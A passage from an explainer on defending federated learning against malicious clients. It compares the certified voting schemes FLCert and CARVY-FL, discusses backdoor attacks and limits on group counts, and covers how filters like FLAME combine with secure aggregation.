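Suppose that 14 of 20 models label a picture as a sandal, three as a sneaker and three as something else. In the worst case, five malicious clients turn five sandal votes into sneaker votes, and the sandal still wins by nine to eight. With six, the sneaker could win. In general, $m$ malicious clients cannot change a correct answer if its lead $d(x)$, adjusted for how the system breaks ties, is at least $2m$. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds:

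$$\text{CA}(m) = \Pr\big[\,d(x) \ge 2m\,\big]$$

The guarantee covers every attack, even one by someone who knows the whole system. An earlier design, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), trains each model on a random sample of clients, and the samples can overlap. With ten malicious clients among 1,000 and samples of ten, about 9.6 per cent of the possible samples include an attacker. An answer is therefore safe if it leads by more than about 19.2 per cent of the votes.

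The guarantee is weaker when clients' data differ, because a random group may have no examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using one preliminary update from each client to estimate which clients have similar data, then spreading those clients over different groups. In the tests, each of 100 clients held examples of only two of the ten digits. The table gives the largest number of malicious clients for which certified accuracy stayed above each level when every client had 50 examples.

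| Certified accuracy | FLCert | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 2 | 5 |
| Above 60% | 3 | 9 |
| Above 40% | 4 | 9 |
| Above 20% | 5 | 9 |

Without an attack, both methods were about 90 per cent accurate. When the server instead put similar clients in the same group, accuracy was only 27 per cent, because each model could recognise just two digits. A single global model had a certified accuracy of almost zero with one malicious client.

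Nakada and colleagues also ran a standard backdoor attack with model replacement. CARVY-FL generally resisted it better than FLCert, but sometimes did worse with ten or more malicious clients. The test put CARVY-FL at a disadvantage by spreading its attackers over as many groups as possible.

CARVY-FL's guarantee may have a gap. Its formula relies on each attacker affecting only one group, but CARVY-FL groups clients by their preliminary updates. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could influence their own placement. A false update might also change how the server sorts honest clients. FLCert avoids this problem by assigning groups by client number, so a malicious client cannot affect anyone else's group.

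The guarantee also depends on the number of models. Twenty groups can never tolerate more than ten malicious clients, whether the federation has 100 members or a billion. To withstand the 100,000 phones in Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate, an operator would need at least 200,000 models and have to run every input through all of them. More groups mean fewer clients in each. In Nakada and colleagues' tests with 100 clients, 20 groups gave the best protection, and CARVY-FL did far worse with 50.

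Voting can also harm honest minorities. If only one clinic has patients with a rare disease, only its model learns to recognise the disease, and the other 19 models can outvote it. Certified accuracy on an ordinary test set would hardly reflect this harm.

### Checking updates that the server cannot see

FLAME, FLTrust, FedSurrogate and Xu and colleagues' method all need each client's update, so an operator cannot simply combine them with secure aggregation.

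Nguyen and colleagues propose a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate an agreed result without any of them seeing the inputs. For example, a client could split the number 6 into 21 and −15 and send one part to each of two servers. Neither part reveals the number, and each server can add up the parts it receives from many clients. Comparing the angles between updates also requires multiplication, for which the servers have to exchange further masked values. The updates stay private only if the servers don't pool what they hold.

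This protects the updates, but the filter may still reject the clinic. If the servers also see which clients the filter rejected, they learn whose data is unusual.

Other defences work with secure aggregation because the server can use them without seeing individual clients' updates. Clients can vote on the finished model, and the server can add noise to the sum. The server can also limit the size of updates if clients can prove that they comply.

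FLCert could use secure aggregation inside each group, because the server needs only the group's combined update. But a sum over five clients hides each client's update less well than a sum over 1,000. CARVY-FL could not use secure aggregation at every stage, because its server forms the groups from each client's individual preliminary update.
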